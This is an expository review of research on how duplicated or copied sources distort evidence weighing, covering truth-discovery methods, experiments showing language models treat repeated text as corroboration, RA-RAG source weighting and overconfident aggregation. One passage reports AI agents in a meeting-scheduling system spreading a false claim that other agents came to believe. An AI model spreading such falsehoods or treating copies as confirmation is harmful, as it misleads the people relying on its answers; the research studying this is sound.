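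If there are too many copies, the method can accept their shared errors as true. Dong and colleagues simulated ten independent sources and nine copiers of one of them. The method generally worked well, but it failed when the independent sources were wrong 90% of the time. Because those sources rarely agreed with each other, the method slightly favored the copied values, then rated the copiers as more accurate and gave them more weight with each round. Adding more independent sources solved the problem.

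### Mistakes that language models share

Two language models can make the same unusual mistake even if neither has seen the other's answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an extreme case in which two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The paper also found that the errors of more accurate models were more correlated, so better models may not solve the problem.

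*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found this pattern. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of that agreement is chance, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options. But a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%.

Forecasts aren't limited to a few possible wrong answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula for correlated sources with normally distributed errors, three forecasts whose errors correlate at 0.77 provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

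If two machine-written pages both wrongly date a bridge to 1731, the shared error is good evidence that they aren't independent but weaker evidence that one copied the other. The models that wrote them may have trained on the same mistaken page, or they may tend to produce the same guess when they lack the information. The difference matters little to someone who only wants the bridge's date, because the second page adds little evidence in either case. It matters more to someone tracing the error, because the error may not have passed from one page to the other.

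### Origin depends on the claim

A page can draw on several origins, so even a complete record of who copied what wouldn't divide pages neatly into dependent and independent ones. Liu and colleagues therefore define origin separately for each claim. Two articles can rely on the same measurement for one claim and have independent evidence for another.

Suppose two newspapers report that a town's air pollution exceeded the legal limit on Tuesday and that more people fell ill. Both take the pollution level from the town's only monitoring station, but one reporter asks the hospital how many patients it admitted, and the other asks a dozen local doctors what they saw. The articles therefore have one origin for the claim about pollution and two for the claim about illness. A program that merges the articles loses some of the evidence about illness, while one that treats them as fully separate counts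 the station's reading twice.

The claim that the pollution made people ill depends on both kinds of evidence. If the station was faulty, both articles could be wrong about the cause even though their evidence of illness was separate. Liu and colleagues handle documents with mixed origins by splitting them into pieces that each have one origin for the claim, or by treating a particular mixture as a separate origin. A system that groups records by known origin would therefore need to regroup them when the claim changes.

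Even when two articles take a claim from the same origin, the second isn't always redundant. Bara points out that two reports can extract different information from the same evidence. If the station publishes hourly readings, one reporter might give the peak and the other the number of hours above the limit. A reader learns more from both reports than from either alone, although a faulty sensor could still make both wrong.

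Copying between websites can be just as patchy. Dong and colleagues assume that every value on a copying site is equally likely to be a copy, but a bookshop might copy nearly all its listings and type one in from the book itself. That listing is independent evidence, even if the shop almost certainly copied the rest.

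## Whether language models count repetition as support

Filters miss some copies, so a language model's input will often contain the same claim several times. The model might follow the *majority*, meaning the answer that the most distinct sources give, or it might follow *repetition*, meaning the answer that appears most often in the text, regardless of how many sources give it.

The two habits are hard to tell apart because a claim with more sources usually has more mentions too. If six websites date the bridge to 1894 and one dates it to 1849, 1894 has more of both. Jin et al. (2024) and Xie et al. (2024) showed that language models tend to follow the majority when texts conflict, but they did not distinguish between the two habits.

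An experimenter can test whether a model counts mentions or sources by changing one while holding the other fixed. Printing a website's paragraph twice under the same name adds a mention but no source, while printing it once and crediting it to two websites instead of one adds a source but no mention. The model should respond only to a change in whichever it counts.

### One account repeated, or two accounts named together

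Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) made this comparison in *Whose Facts Win?*, using 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models came from four families and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers built 7,440 pairs of tables about invented people, buildings, events and other entities, so that no model could already know the answers. Both tables in a pair described the same entity but differed in one detail, such as a date of birth.

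The sources were invented too: government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media accounts. Each model had to choose between answers A and B, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each. They measured the effect of naming the sources like this:

source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A with no sources named)

If a model gives A a probability of 50% when no sources are named and 60% when a government agency backs A and a social media account backs B, its preference for the agency is 10 percentage points. Across the 13 models, government agencies ranked first, newspapers ranked second, and individuals and social media accounts ranked last.

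Schuster and colleagues then tested the strongest kind of source against the weakest. One answer always came from a government table shown once. The other came from one or two social media accounts, in a table shown once or twice. The numbers below are the average shifts in the models' preferences, in percentage points, compared with a single account's table shown once.

| | Table appears once | Table appears twice |
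|---|---|---|
| One social media account | starting point | 30.0 |
| Two social media accounts | 6.2 | 33.9 |

All 13 models favored social media over the government whenever the table appeared twice, even if both copies were attributed to the same account. They still favored the government when a single copy was attributed to two accounts.

The second copy from the same account should not have moved the models. A second account might deserve some weight, depending on whether it copied the first, which the prompt didn't reveal. But it should carry the same weight whether the prompt prints the shared table once or twice. The models moved by 6.2 points when the table was printed once and 33.9 when it was printed twice, so at least one of those responses must be wrong. How a system splits or merges records can therefore change the weight of evidence, as Liu and colleagues also found. Going by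 these averages, an extra mention moved the models by nearly 30 points and an extra account by about 5. These estimates are rough, because they come from subtracting averages that count the size of each change and ignore its direction.

Repetition also influenced the models when the repeated table had no named source. They normally preferred a table with a named source to one without, but most switched to the unsourced table when it appeared twice. Repetition had a stronger effect when neither table had a named source, so credibility did limit its influence a little.

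The forced choice may exaggerate what would happen in ordinary use, where a model can decline to pick a side. In a separate test without repetition, the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", the sensible reply to two equally plausible tables. Seven of the 13 models gave it less than 4% probability, whether or not the tables had named sources, but Qwen2.5-32B gave it 59% when no sources were named.

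A similar pattern appears in tests of peer pressure, where a model sees other speakers endorse a wrong answer. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that repeating an assertion can exert about as much pressure as several distinct speakers. Its working hypothesis is that models may treat repeated assertions as if they were accumulating independent evidence.

People have a comparable weakness. In the *illusory truth effect*, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s, people rate a statement as more accurate if they have encountered it before. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which repetition outweighed the credibility of the source. Seeing the statement again is enough to produce the effect, whereas the double counting that Enke and Zimmermann studied involves calculation. People and models behave similarly here, but these experiments don't show that the causes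 are the same.

### Telling or training a model to ignore copies

Schuster and colleagues tried a simple remedy, which was to tell the models to identify the sources behind each option and assess their credibility. They added, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." These instructions moved the models back toward their original ranking of sources, but in most cases didn't fully restore it. They reduced the influence of one repeated account more than that of two accounts with a table each.

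One reason may be that a model can recognise a problem without acting on it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave models proposed answers to logic problems and tested separately whether the models could check an answer and whether they would use it. Models that had correctly rejected an answer in the checking test went on to adopt it 93 to 100% of the time. The study tested wrong answers rather than repeated ones, so the comparison is loose, but the result suggests that a model that can recognise a copy won't necessarily discount it.

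Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues took Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in their study, and kept a frozen copy as a "teacher" while adjusting a second copy, the "student". The teacher saw each pair of conflicting tables without repetition. The student saw the same pair, and also a version in which one table appeared twice. Training then minimised this quantity:

L = 0.2 · D(teacher without repeat, student without repeat) + 0.8 · D(teacher without repeat, student with repeat)

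Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and equals zero when they match. The first term keeps the student's ordinary source preferences close to the teacher's. The second term, which has four times the weight, pushes the student to answer as though the extra table weren't there.

The researchers trained the student on newspapers and private individuals, then tested it on government agencies and social media accounts. They combined the training with a prompt about source credibility. In tests of a government table against an unattributed one, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The student kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5. In tests of government against social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

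After training, the student treated two accounts with separate tables more like two accounts sharing one. This is more consistent, but the original models gave very little weight to a second account when the two shared a table. If the student has learned to do the same everywhere, it could also ignore real corroboration.

The experiment is also an easy case in one respect, as Schuster and colleagues acknowledge. The repeated tables were identical, so a simple program could have deleted them before they reached the model. Copies on the web are often reworded, and the researchers don't know whether their training would carry over to more realistic conflicts.

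### Ten versions of one argument

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested how language models treat reworded copies. He built GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 contested yes/no questions, such as "Does caffeine improve long-term memory?", and 15,058 documents. To find the documents, he searched Google for statements of the "yes" and "no" answers to each question. Two language models then labeled each document's position. He kept the paragraph from each document that was most relevant to the question, without the web address or date.

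He first recorded each model's answer without documents, then supplied up to ten documents that all argued for the opposite answer. The documents were distinct in one condition and were another language model's paraphrases of a single document in the other. The rates below are averages over 200 randomly chosen questions. The last two columns give the mean number of documents it took to change an answer, counting only answers that did change.

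| Model | Answers changed by distinct documents | Answers changed by paraphrases | Distinct documents needed | Paraphrases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Paraphrases changed more answers in every model, but distinct documents changed them sooner. In Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents changed more answers when there were only one or two, and paraphrases changed more in longer lists. Naphade's counting method could explain part of the difference in the last two columns. If paraphrases eventually changed some answers that distinct documents never changed, those late changes would raise the average for paraphrases.

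The clearest sign of a mistake is that it took about two paraphrases on average to change an answer. Many answers therefore stayed the same after the first version of an argument and changed after a later one that said the same thing. A few of those changes may have happened because the later wording was clearer, but a reader who recognised the argument would have had little reason to change their answer.

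Naphade's conclusion that the models valued repetition *more* than separate support is less certain. Three quarters of the documents in GroupQA have a strength label of "weak". One document counted as evidence against the economic benefits of diamond mining is a reference-list entry about mining and rice farming in Liberia. A model might reasonably find ten clean paraphrases of one decent argument more convincing than a set of documents that includes texts like that. The average question also has fewer than five documents on each side, so many questions couldn't supply ten distinct opposing documents. If the paraphrased lists were longer than the opposing lists on those questions, the number of texts explains some of the gap.

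When Naphade began with one document for each side, the models changed their answers less often and needed more documents to do so. Llama-3.1-70B now responded more to distinct documents than to paraphrases, but paraphrases still had the stronger effect in some tests on smaller models. Naphade suggests that retrieval systems should deliberately fetch dissenting views.

Asking the models to reason step by step helped little, moving the probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point on average. But the request came after the model's first answer, so this is weak evidence about models that reason before answering. Llama-3.1-70B was also poor at reporting what had influenced it. Naphade asked it which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right one on 26% of questions, compared with roughly 11% expected from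 guessing.

### Larger models moved less

Naphade also found that larger models shifted less when they read documents, whatever those documents were. His measure, *plasticity*, is the average size of the change in the probability of "yes". Across ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, he fitted this curve, where x is the number of parameters in billions:

plasticity = 0.180 · x^(−0.097)

The curve falls modestly, from 0.18 for a model with 1 billion parameters to about 0.12 for one with 70 billion. Size accounts for less than half of the variation between models.

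Naphade also gives a starker comparison, with a plasticity of 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B and ten times that for DeepSeek-R1-8B, but this probably exaggerates the difference. Both figures are close to the change in each model's average probability of "yes", in which a shift towards "yes" on one question cancels a shift towards "no" on another. An average movement of under one percentage point would also be hard to reconcile with the 12% of answers that Llama-3.1-70B changed when it read the full set of documents.

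A model that changes its answer less often may be less responsive to all evidence, including good evidence, rather than better at detecting copies. Llama-3.1-70B changed its answer less often than the smaller models in both conditions, but it still changed more often for paraphrases than for distinct documents. In the experiments by Schuster and colleagues, the 72-billion-parameter model followed the repeated table, as all the other models did.

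### When copies make no difference

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, got a very different result. They asked models 1,900 questions about invented events, each with one short correct answer that no document disputed. The models had to find the answer in one to five documents, which were exact copies of one document, paraphrases of it, or accounts of the same event in different genres, such as a news report, a blog post and an encyclopedia article. Without any documents, the models got at most 4% of the questions right.

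| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.2% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 77.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.6% | 66.3% | 67.3% | 86.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 80.1% |

Copies and paraphrases barely changed accuracy and occasionally lowered it. Documents from other genres raised it by 11 to 24 points. To check whether those documents had simply stated the answer in more obvious words, the researchers retested Llama-3.1-8B on only the 252 questions where no document contained the answer's wording or a close match. Its accuracy still rose from 41.7% with one document to 64.7% with five genres.

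The models benefited from variety and not from repetition, but this doesn't show that they gave extra weight to independent confirmation. Some genres were much easier for the models to use than others. Given a single encyclopedia article, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 53% for a single social media text. Every set of five genres included an encyclopedia article. Gemma-3-12B scored slightly higher with one encyclopedia article (82.4%) than with all five genres, although the two figures come from partly different questions. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from having one text that the models could easily use.

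The results of Ross and colleagues are compatible with the others because repetition can change an answer only if there is another answer to choose. In their experiment, a model that failed with one document had usually failed to extract the answer, and it had the same difficulty with four more copies. Schuster and colleagues gave their models two equally readable answers and no other way to decide between them, so repeating a table could determine which one a model chose. GroupQA falls between these cases because the documents in its main test agreed with each other but disagreed with the model's initial answer.

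The outcome measures differ too. Ross and colleagues recorded whether the final answer was right, while Schuster and colleagues recorded probabilities. Only the second measure can detect a copy that raises an answer's probability from 60% to 90%. If every page an assistant finds dates the bridge to 1894, the first page is enough to produce that answer, and five copies can affect only how certain the assistant appears. If another page gives 1849, the copies can also affect which date the assistant chooses.

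Such disagreements are not rare in search results. In *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026) collected 1,814 real questions with about ten web paragraphs each. For 57.2% of the questions, sources explicitly contradicted one another. The researchers built the collection to test how models handle conflict, so contradictions may well be less common in everyday searches.

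### The first falsehood and its position

A false claim can easily mislead a language model even without repetition. *MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models on questions that each model could answer correctly without help. A single false passage made the models switch to its wrong answer in 75.4% of cases. The rate fell to 21.0% when a correct passage accompanied the false one.

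That second figure hides a large effect of order. The models chose the false answer 38.1% of the time when the false passage came first and 3.9% of the time when the correct passage did. Researchers testing repetition could easily mistake this for an effect of counting, since adding a copy of a false text also makes a false text more likely to come first. Schuster and colleagues avoided the problem by testing every order of the tables. The problem hardly arises in Naphade's main test, because all the documents argued for the same side.

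For a search assistant, the two effects could add up. If a search returns five copied pages and one careful page in random order, a copied page will come first five times out of six.

### Removing copies from conversations and news

Researchers can also measure the influence of copies by removing them and asking the model again. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) does this with AI agents that arrange meetings through shared message boards. Some agents falsely claimed that a participant would be travelling all week. In 220 cases where other agents had believed this, the researchers asked those agents the same question again. When the agents could see the full conversation, 58% of their answers were still false. After the researchers removed the messages that a scoring method had rated most responsible for the false belief, only 2% were false.

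Removing only the most influential message still left 50% of answers false, so the other messages were enough to sustain the belief. This doesn't show that every repetition added to the agents' confidence, because any one of the messages might have been enough. Even so, correcting one page will do little if its copies remain.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) applies the same idea to news, where many reports come from one agency story or press release. Language models judged which claims to accept in a simulated news stream. The researchers grouped reports that appeared to copy one another and showed the judge only one report from each group. This cut the share of copied lies accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points across four judges, while the share of true claims accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average.

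The researchers also inserted false claims into 15,084 real articles, which are much closer than invented tables to what a search assistant reads. The model phi4 accepted 57 to 67% of these claims when it saw all the copies, and 9% of the plainly copied ones when it saw one report per group. The result suggests that the judges had been treating copies as confirmation.

### Models of late 2026

Most of the models in these experiments are small or date from 2024 and 2025. Shao and colleagues tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on a yes/no question with six reports from two sources. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were, which shared a source, and how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other, which was enough information to calculate the right probability.

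Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol accounted for repetition almost perfectly. Out of 2,976 cases, all but one or two of their answers were within a tenth of a percentage point of the exact probability. When three agreeing reports should have counted as 1.702 independent ones, Opus gave them a weight of 1.700 and Sol 1.702. Both models treated word-for-word copies and paraphrases almost the same.

Smaller and older models did much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three exact repeats of one source's claim the weight of 2.9 independent reports, Qwen2.5-32B gave them the weight of 3.4, and Gemma-3-27B 5.5. With Haiku's weighting, a claim that started at 50% probability would rise to about 86%, when it should rise only to 65%. GPT-6 Luna erred differently, often repeating the starting probability from the prompt.

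Models seem to give more accurate answers when they work through the problem first. Opus and Sol ran with their reasoning modes on, while Haiku and Luna ran with theirs off. Haiku could still write out some steps before its answer, and it came within a tenth of a point of the exact probability in 375 of 998 cases. In a later run, Shao and colleagues told it to write only the answer. Its replies shrank from about 189 tokens to 15, and the number of near-exact answers fell to 75. Because the two runs took place at different times, the instruction may not explain the whole drop.

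In another run, the prompt described the dependence only in words, on a four-step scale, and omitted the figures needed for an exact calculation. Opus matched the exact probability in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had previously matched it in all 998. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable without those figures, and both models still adjusted their answers to the degree of dependence.

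This test mainly measures arithmetic, because the prompt had already done the hardest part by identifying the reports that shared a source. None of these experiments had a model search the live web, choose its own pages and work out which were copies. The test fairly closely resembles a user giving Opus six pages about the bridge and explaining that five were copied from the first. When an assistant finds the six pages on its own, its context may contain no evidence of the copying.

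## How agreement scores produce overconfidence

Some systems combine sources with a formula instead of leaving a language model to weigh them as it reads. More complex formulas learn how much weight to give each source, usually by measuring how often it agrees with the others. This avoids checking facts by hand, and it works well if the sources make mistakes independently. But if some sources copy others, the program can learn to give the copies the most weight.

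*Truth discovery* methods jointly estimate which claims are true and which sources are reliable. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) reviews them. Researchers have since applied the idea of scoring claims by agreement to AI systems. For example, *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) estimates the reliability of each small claim by voting across several evidence sources. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024), Hwang, Park and colleagues go further with a system called RA-RAG (reliability-aware RAG), which learns a weight for every source.

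### Learning trust from agreement

Before RA-RAG answers any user, it rates its sources on a set of test questions:

1. A language model answers each question once per source, using only that source's documents, or replies "I don't know". The program groups answers that mean the same thing.
2. Every source starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the program accepts the answer with the most weight behind it.
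3. The program scores each source by the share of its answers that match the accepted ones, leaving out the questions it couldn't answer.
4. It turns each score w into a new weight, v = N·w − 1, where N is the number of sources.
5. It votes again with the new weights and repeats the process until they settle.

The formula in step 4 gives a weight of zero to a source that matches the accepted answer only one time in N, and more weight to sources that match more often. No step uses the true answers, so the program's "reliability" measures how often a source agrees with the winner of a vote in which it took part.

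RA-RAG checks its sources from most to least trusted until it has found a few that can answer the question (four in the main experiments). It then takes a weighted vote among them.

Hwang and colleagues give an example in which this works well. The question was when season 8 of the TV series *Shameless* would return. Two sources gave November 2018, one gave November 2017, and three had no answer. A plain vote picks 2018, which is wrong. But RA-RAG had estimated the reliability of the two sources for 2018 at 26% and 32%, and that of the source for 2017 at 89%. The formula therefore gives November 2017 a score of 4.34 and November 2018 a score of 1.48.

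### When three of five sources share a mistake

Suppose five websites each list the opening dates of the same five bridges. Sites A and B researched the dates separately and got them all right. Site C wrote 1894 for a bridge that opened in 1849, and sites D and E copied C's whole list. All five sites agree about the other four bridges.

| | A and B | C, D and E |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of each site | 100% | 80% |
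| First vote on the disputed date | 2 | 3 |
| Estimated reliability of each site | 80% | 100% |
| New weight of each site | 3 | 4 |
| Second vote on the disputed date | 6 | 12 |

The copies win the first vote by three to two, so the program accepts 1894 and lowers its reliability estimates for A and B because they disagreed. It now rates the less reliable sources as more reliable. The wrong date's share of the vote rises from 60% in the first round to 67% in the second. Further rounds change nothing, because the accepted dates stay the same.

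The problem also affects new questions. If C, D and E share a mistake about a sixth bridge, their wrong date gets 12 votes to 6. RA-RAG's shortcut makes this worse. A program that stops after four sources will consult the three copies and only one of the careful sites, so the wrong date wins by 12 to 3, or 80% of the vote. If it stops after three, it consults only the copies and the wrong date gets every vote.

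The copying causes this, not the poor quality of the sites. If C, D and E were as accurate as before but each got a different bridge wrong, each wrong date would get one vote against four for the correct date. The program would then accept all five correct dates and rate every site correctly.

RA-RAG returns only the winning answer, and Hwang and colleagues don't present the vote shares as probabilities. A system that showed users the shares as probabilities would give 1894 a higher probability as it refined its weights. But if we count the three copies as one source, only one source supports 1894 and two support the other date. At the reliability of 0.65 used earlier, and with these two dates as the only candidates, 1894 is about 35% likely.

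Copy detection, such as the 2009 method by Dong and colleagues, can sometimes correct this. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) gives the method's formula for reducing a copier's vote. If the method put the probability that D and E had copied at 100%, and assumed that copiers take 80% of their values from elsewhere, D would get 0.2 of a vote and E 0.04. With C's full vote, the total would be 1.24, less than the 2 votes for 1849. But if the method uses the majority answer to identify shared mistakes, A and B would seem to share one.

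### What the tests of RA-RAG include

Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on nine artificial sources. Each had documents for about 60% of the questions. The reliable sources gave correct information 90% of the time and the unreliable ones only 10% of the time. These are the shares of questions from Natural Questions that each method got right with the model Llama3-8B:

| Unreliable sources | Ordinary RAG | Plain vote | RA-RAG | Vote using the true reliabilities |
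|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 61.2% | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 5 of 9 | 40.9% | 55.7% | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| 7 of 9 | 29.4% | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG does no better than a plain vote when almost every source is reliable, but much better when most are unreliable. It does about as well as a program given the true reliabilities, which is surprising when seven of nine sources are unreliable, because a method that learns from the majority should then be misled.

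The researchers generated each source independently, and whenever a source had to be wrong, it picked one of nine wrong answers at random. With seven unreliable sources, an average question gets about 3.9 wrong answers and 1.5 right ones, but each particular wrong answer gets only about 0.4 votes. The truth is therefore still the most popular answer on average, which gives the program something to learn from. If all seven had given the same wrong answer, it would have had nearly 3.8 votes to the truth's 1.5, and the program would probably have rated the unreliable sources as the most reliable.

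The benchmark does contain a kind of copying. The correct documents for each question paraphrase material from Wikipedia, so sources that are right often share an origin. But only correct information is copied, which makes agreement a better guide to the truth than it would be on the open web. Hwang and colleagues did not test sources that copy each other's errors. The limitations they list include specialised topics with few sources to compare and the hacking of trusted accounts, but not copying.

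They also tried the rating method on real claims by two politicians and on posts from a social media account that shares breaking news. For each claim, the program read 20 results from Google News. It estimated that 17.5% of the first politician's claims were true (the actual figure was 16.5%), compared with 53.9% for the second politician (actual 60.6%) and 66.0% for the account (actual 73.8%). These are good estimates, but the politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and the news results may have included PolitiFact's verdicts or articles that repeated them. If so, the estimates for the politicians were partly based on those verdicts.

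### Confidence that grows with every report

Bara measured overconfidence, which is a separate problem from choosing the wrong answer. He used the same kind of task as in his test of similarity filters, in which a small language model estimates an invented company's revenue from a short memo. A formula then combined several estimates into a best guess and a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue 95 times out of 100. *Coverage* is the share of intervals that actually contain it. Coverage far below 0.95 means the formula is overconfident.

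Bara first held the evidence fixed. For each of 300 companies, the model read a single memo between 1 and 32 times, and the formula treated every reading as an independent report. Coverage fell from 0.940 with one reading to 0.263 with 32, so the 95% intervals then contained the true value only about a quarter of the time.

The intervals became too narrow because the formula relies on errors canceling out. Averaging 32 independent reports divides the typical error by √32, or about 5.7, but averaging 32 readings of the same memo reduced it by only about a tenth, from roughly 96 to 87. The companies' revenues averaged about 500. With 32 readings, the actual errors were about 5.5 times as large as the formula's uncertainty estimate implied.

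The language model supplied only revenue figures, and this confidence came from the formula that turned them into intervals. When Bara put the same figures into a second formula that accounted for the reports' shared memo, coverage stayed between 0.850 and 0.940 however many reports he added. A developer could therefore start with a model that isn't overconfident and still build an overconfident system by combining its answers with a formula that ignores their shared source.

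A large number of reports can be good evidence if they have separate origins. Bara also fixed the number of reports at 16 and varied how many memos they came from. With one memo, the formula that assumed independence had a coverage of 0.400. With 16 memos, one for each report, its coverage was 0.927, the same as the formula that accounted for origins. A rule that discounted reports just because there were many of them would have lost good evidence in the 16-memo case.

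### Agents that misread in the same way

The second formula did much better than the first, but its coverage still slipped to 0.850 at worst. It assumed that the memo's own error was common to all the reports while each reading added a separate error of its own. Under that assumption, the average of m reports has an error variance of:

σ² + ν²/m

Here σ² is the variance of the memo's error, which Bara estimated at about 2,519, and ν² is the variance of the reading errors, which Bara estimated at about 5,108. Rereading a memo enough times should remove the reading errors and leave only the memo's error, which has a typical size of about 50.

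That didn't happen. Different readings of the same memo tended to go wrong in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.719 between their errors. If γ stands for this correlation, the variance becomes:

σ² + γν² + (1 − γ)ν²/m

Only the last term shrinks as m grows. With Bara's estimates, the typical error cannot fall below about 79. However many times this model reads one memo, its readings are worth at most 1.23 independent reports. Readings with separate errors could have been worth up to 3.

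Agreement scores can produce overconfidence because a developer who starts ten agents is often running one model ten times. Each run has the same parameters and so the same weaknesses, even if randomness in the wording makes the answers look different. Bara's memos gave revenue for one part of the business directly, for another as a percentage of the first, and for a third as growth since an earlier quarter. A model that tends to apply the growth rate to the wrong figure may do so most times it reads them.

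Once the formula allowed for the correlation, coverage was between 0.940 and 0.953 for every number of reports. Bara treats this result as exploratory because he tried the correction only after seeing the simpler formula fail. He estimated the 0.719 from a separate set of 100 companies, so he didn't tune it to the results it was meant to explain. But the estimate comes from one small model and one artificial kind of document, and other models could share more or fewer of their errors.

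The correlation applies to readings of the same memo. When the model read 16 different memos, most of its errors cancelled out, and the typical error of the combined estimate was only about 23. So a new document helped far more than a new agent did. Using different models for the agents might also help, but the shared errors between models described earlier suggest it wouldn't solve the problem.

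RA-RAG has a related weakness because it uses one language model to read every source. Hwang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B documents that had nothing to do with the question, so it should have replied "I don't know". On a set of trivia questions, it gave the correct answer anyway 26% of the time, presumably from its parametric memory, and made up some other answer 23% of the time. If this happens with several sources, answers from the model's memory are counted as votes from separate sources. RA-RAG therefore checks each answer against the documents and discards those that don't match, which cut these rates to 4% and 5%.

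### More paths or more sources

Some systems ask the language model how likely a claim is instead of using the formula. In *GraphEcho*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how repetition affects the answer, using networks of linked evidence that an AI agent can explore step by step. One experimental observation might appear in a network as a result, a conclusion and a table entry. An agent that reaches the claim from all three has followed three paths that depend on the same observation.

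The researchers invented claims, so the models couldn't already know whether they were true. Each model gave a probability when it saw one path from one source, five paths from one source, and five paths from five sources. The two five-path versions used the same wording for the evidence and differed only in the sources named in the labels. The figures are averages over 200 claims, each shown in five orders.

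| Model | One path, one source | Five paths, one source | Five paths, five sources | Effect of more paths | Effect of more sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.1% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% | +7.47 points | +0.42 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.0% | 83.2% | 89.1% | −1.85 points | +6.00 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.2% | 71.7% | 79.6% | −4.49 points | +7.96 points |

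Qwen3-4B became much more confident when the same observation appeared five times, but its confidence depended little on whether the five paths had separate sources. This is nearly the opposite of what the evidence warranted. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini raised their probabilities for separate sources and lowered them for repetition. Lowering them for repetition is better than raising them, but it is still a mistake, because finding an observation in a second place is no reason to doubt it.

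The models may also have given real corroboration too little weight. If one source takes a claim from even odds to 76.2%, five independent sources of the same quality should take it above 99%, but GPT-5-mini reached only 79.6%. The models may have started from different odds or treated the sources as less than fully independent, so 99% isn't necessarily the correct answer. Still, a model can also err by being underconfident, and one that ignores both kinds of agreement, like Qwen3-1.7B, doesn't weigh evidence well either.

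The number of sources a model reports is a poor guide to how they affect its probability estimate. When shown five paths from one source, Qwen3-8B typically counted five supporting sources but lowered its estimate, while Qwen3-4B typically counted none and raised its estimate.

The results changed when the evidence conflicted. Wang and colleagues gave the models one supporting and one opposing source, then added four more paths to the supporting one. The balance of evidence hadn't changed, but Qwen3-1.7B's rate of "supported" verdicts rose by 69.4 points and its probability by 27.8 points. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5-mini kept the same verdict but raised their probabilities by 4.7 and 5.5 points, so testing only their verdicts would have shown no effect from repetition. This time Qwen3-4B was the model that barely changed, so a model's reaction to repetition in one setting is weak evidence of its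 reaction in another.

When the models chose their own path through the network, repetition also used up some of the six moves each model had. After the researchers added the extra paths, the share of moves spent on evidence from a source already seen rose in all four models, by 6 to 39 percentage points. The share of available sources that GPT-5-mini reached fell by 31 points. An agent can therefore finish a long search having seen little more than one observation.

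Labels and instructions did little to stop repeated evidence from raising Qwen3-4B's stated probability. Five paths raised it by about 7.5 points when identifiers showed which paths had the same origin, and by 7.2 points when the model was also told to count distinct origins. When a program grouped the equivalent paths before the model saw them, the increase was 0.05 points. Wang and colleagues also trained the model with rewards for correct verdicts and for finding new sources, and penalties for returning to old ones. Its accuracy when exploring the invented evidence rose by 41.5 points, but five paths still raised its stated probability by 7.35 points when it read them without exploring.

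These probabilities are only what the models wrote when asked. Wang and colleagues warn that they don't show how well calibrated the models are, and nobody can check them against the truth because the claims were fictional. The experiment shows which changes moved the models' stated confidence, including some that added no evidence.

### Two papers from one trial

A clinical trial often produces several papers, such as a main report, a safety analysis and a long-term follow-up. Each may add useful detail, but they all come from the same trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models treat such papers as one study.

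One of their cases concerns erenumab, a drug that reduces the frequency of migraines. The model first received evidence from the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The two further papers were a later analysis of STRIVE and the main report of a separate trial called ARISE. In one task, the model had to identify which of the two added independent evidence. In another, it received the original evidence with one of the further papers and had to assess the evidence as a whole, including whether it contained independent corroboration. The model did the tasks in separate conversations, so it couldn't refer to its earlier answer.

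The researchers used three cases of this kind, about migraine, asthma and kidney disease. GPT-5.5 picked the independent trial in all 10 calls for each case. But when it judged the evidence as a whole, it counted the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 5 calls for each case. In all 45 control calls, with either an exact repeat or nothing new, it correctly reported a duplicate or no change.

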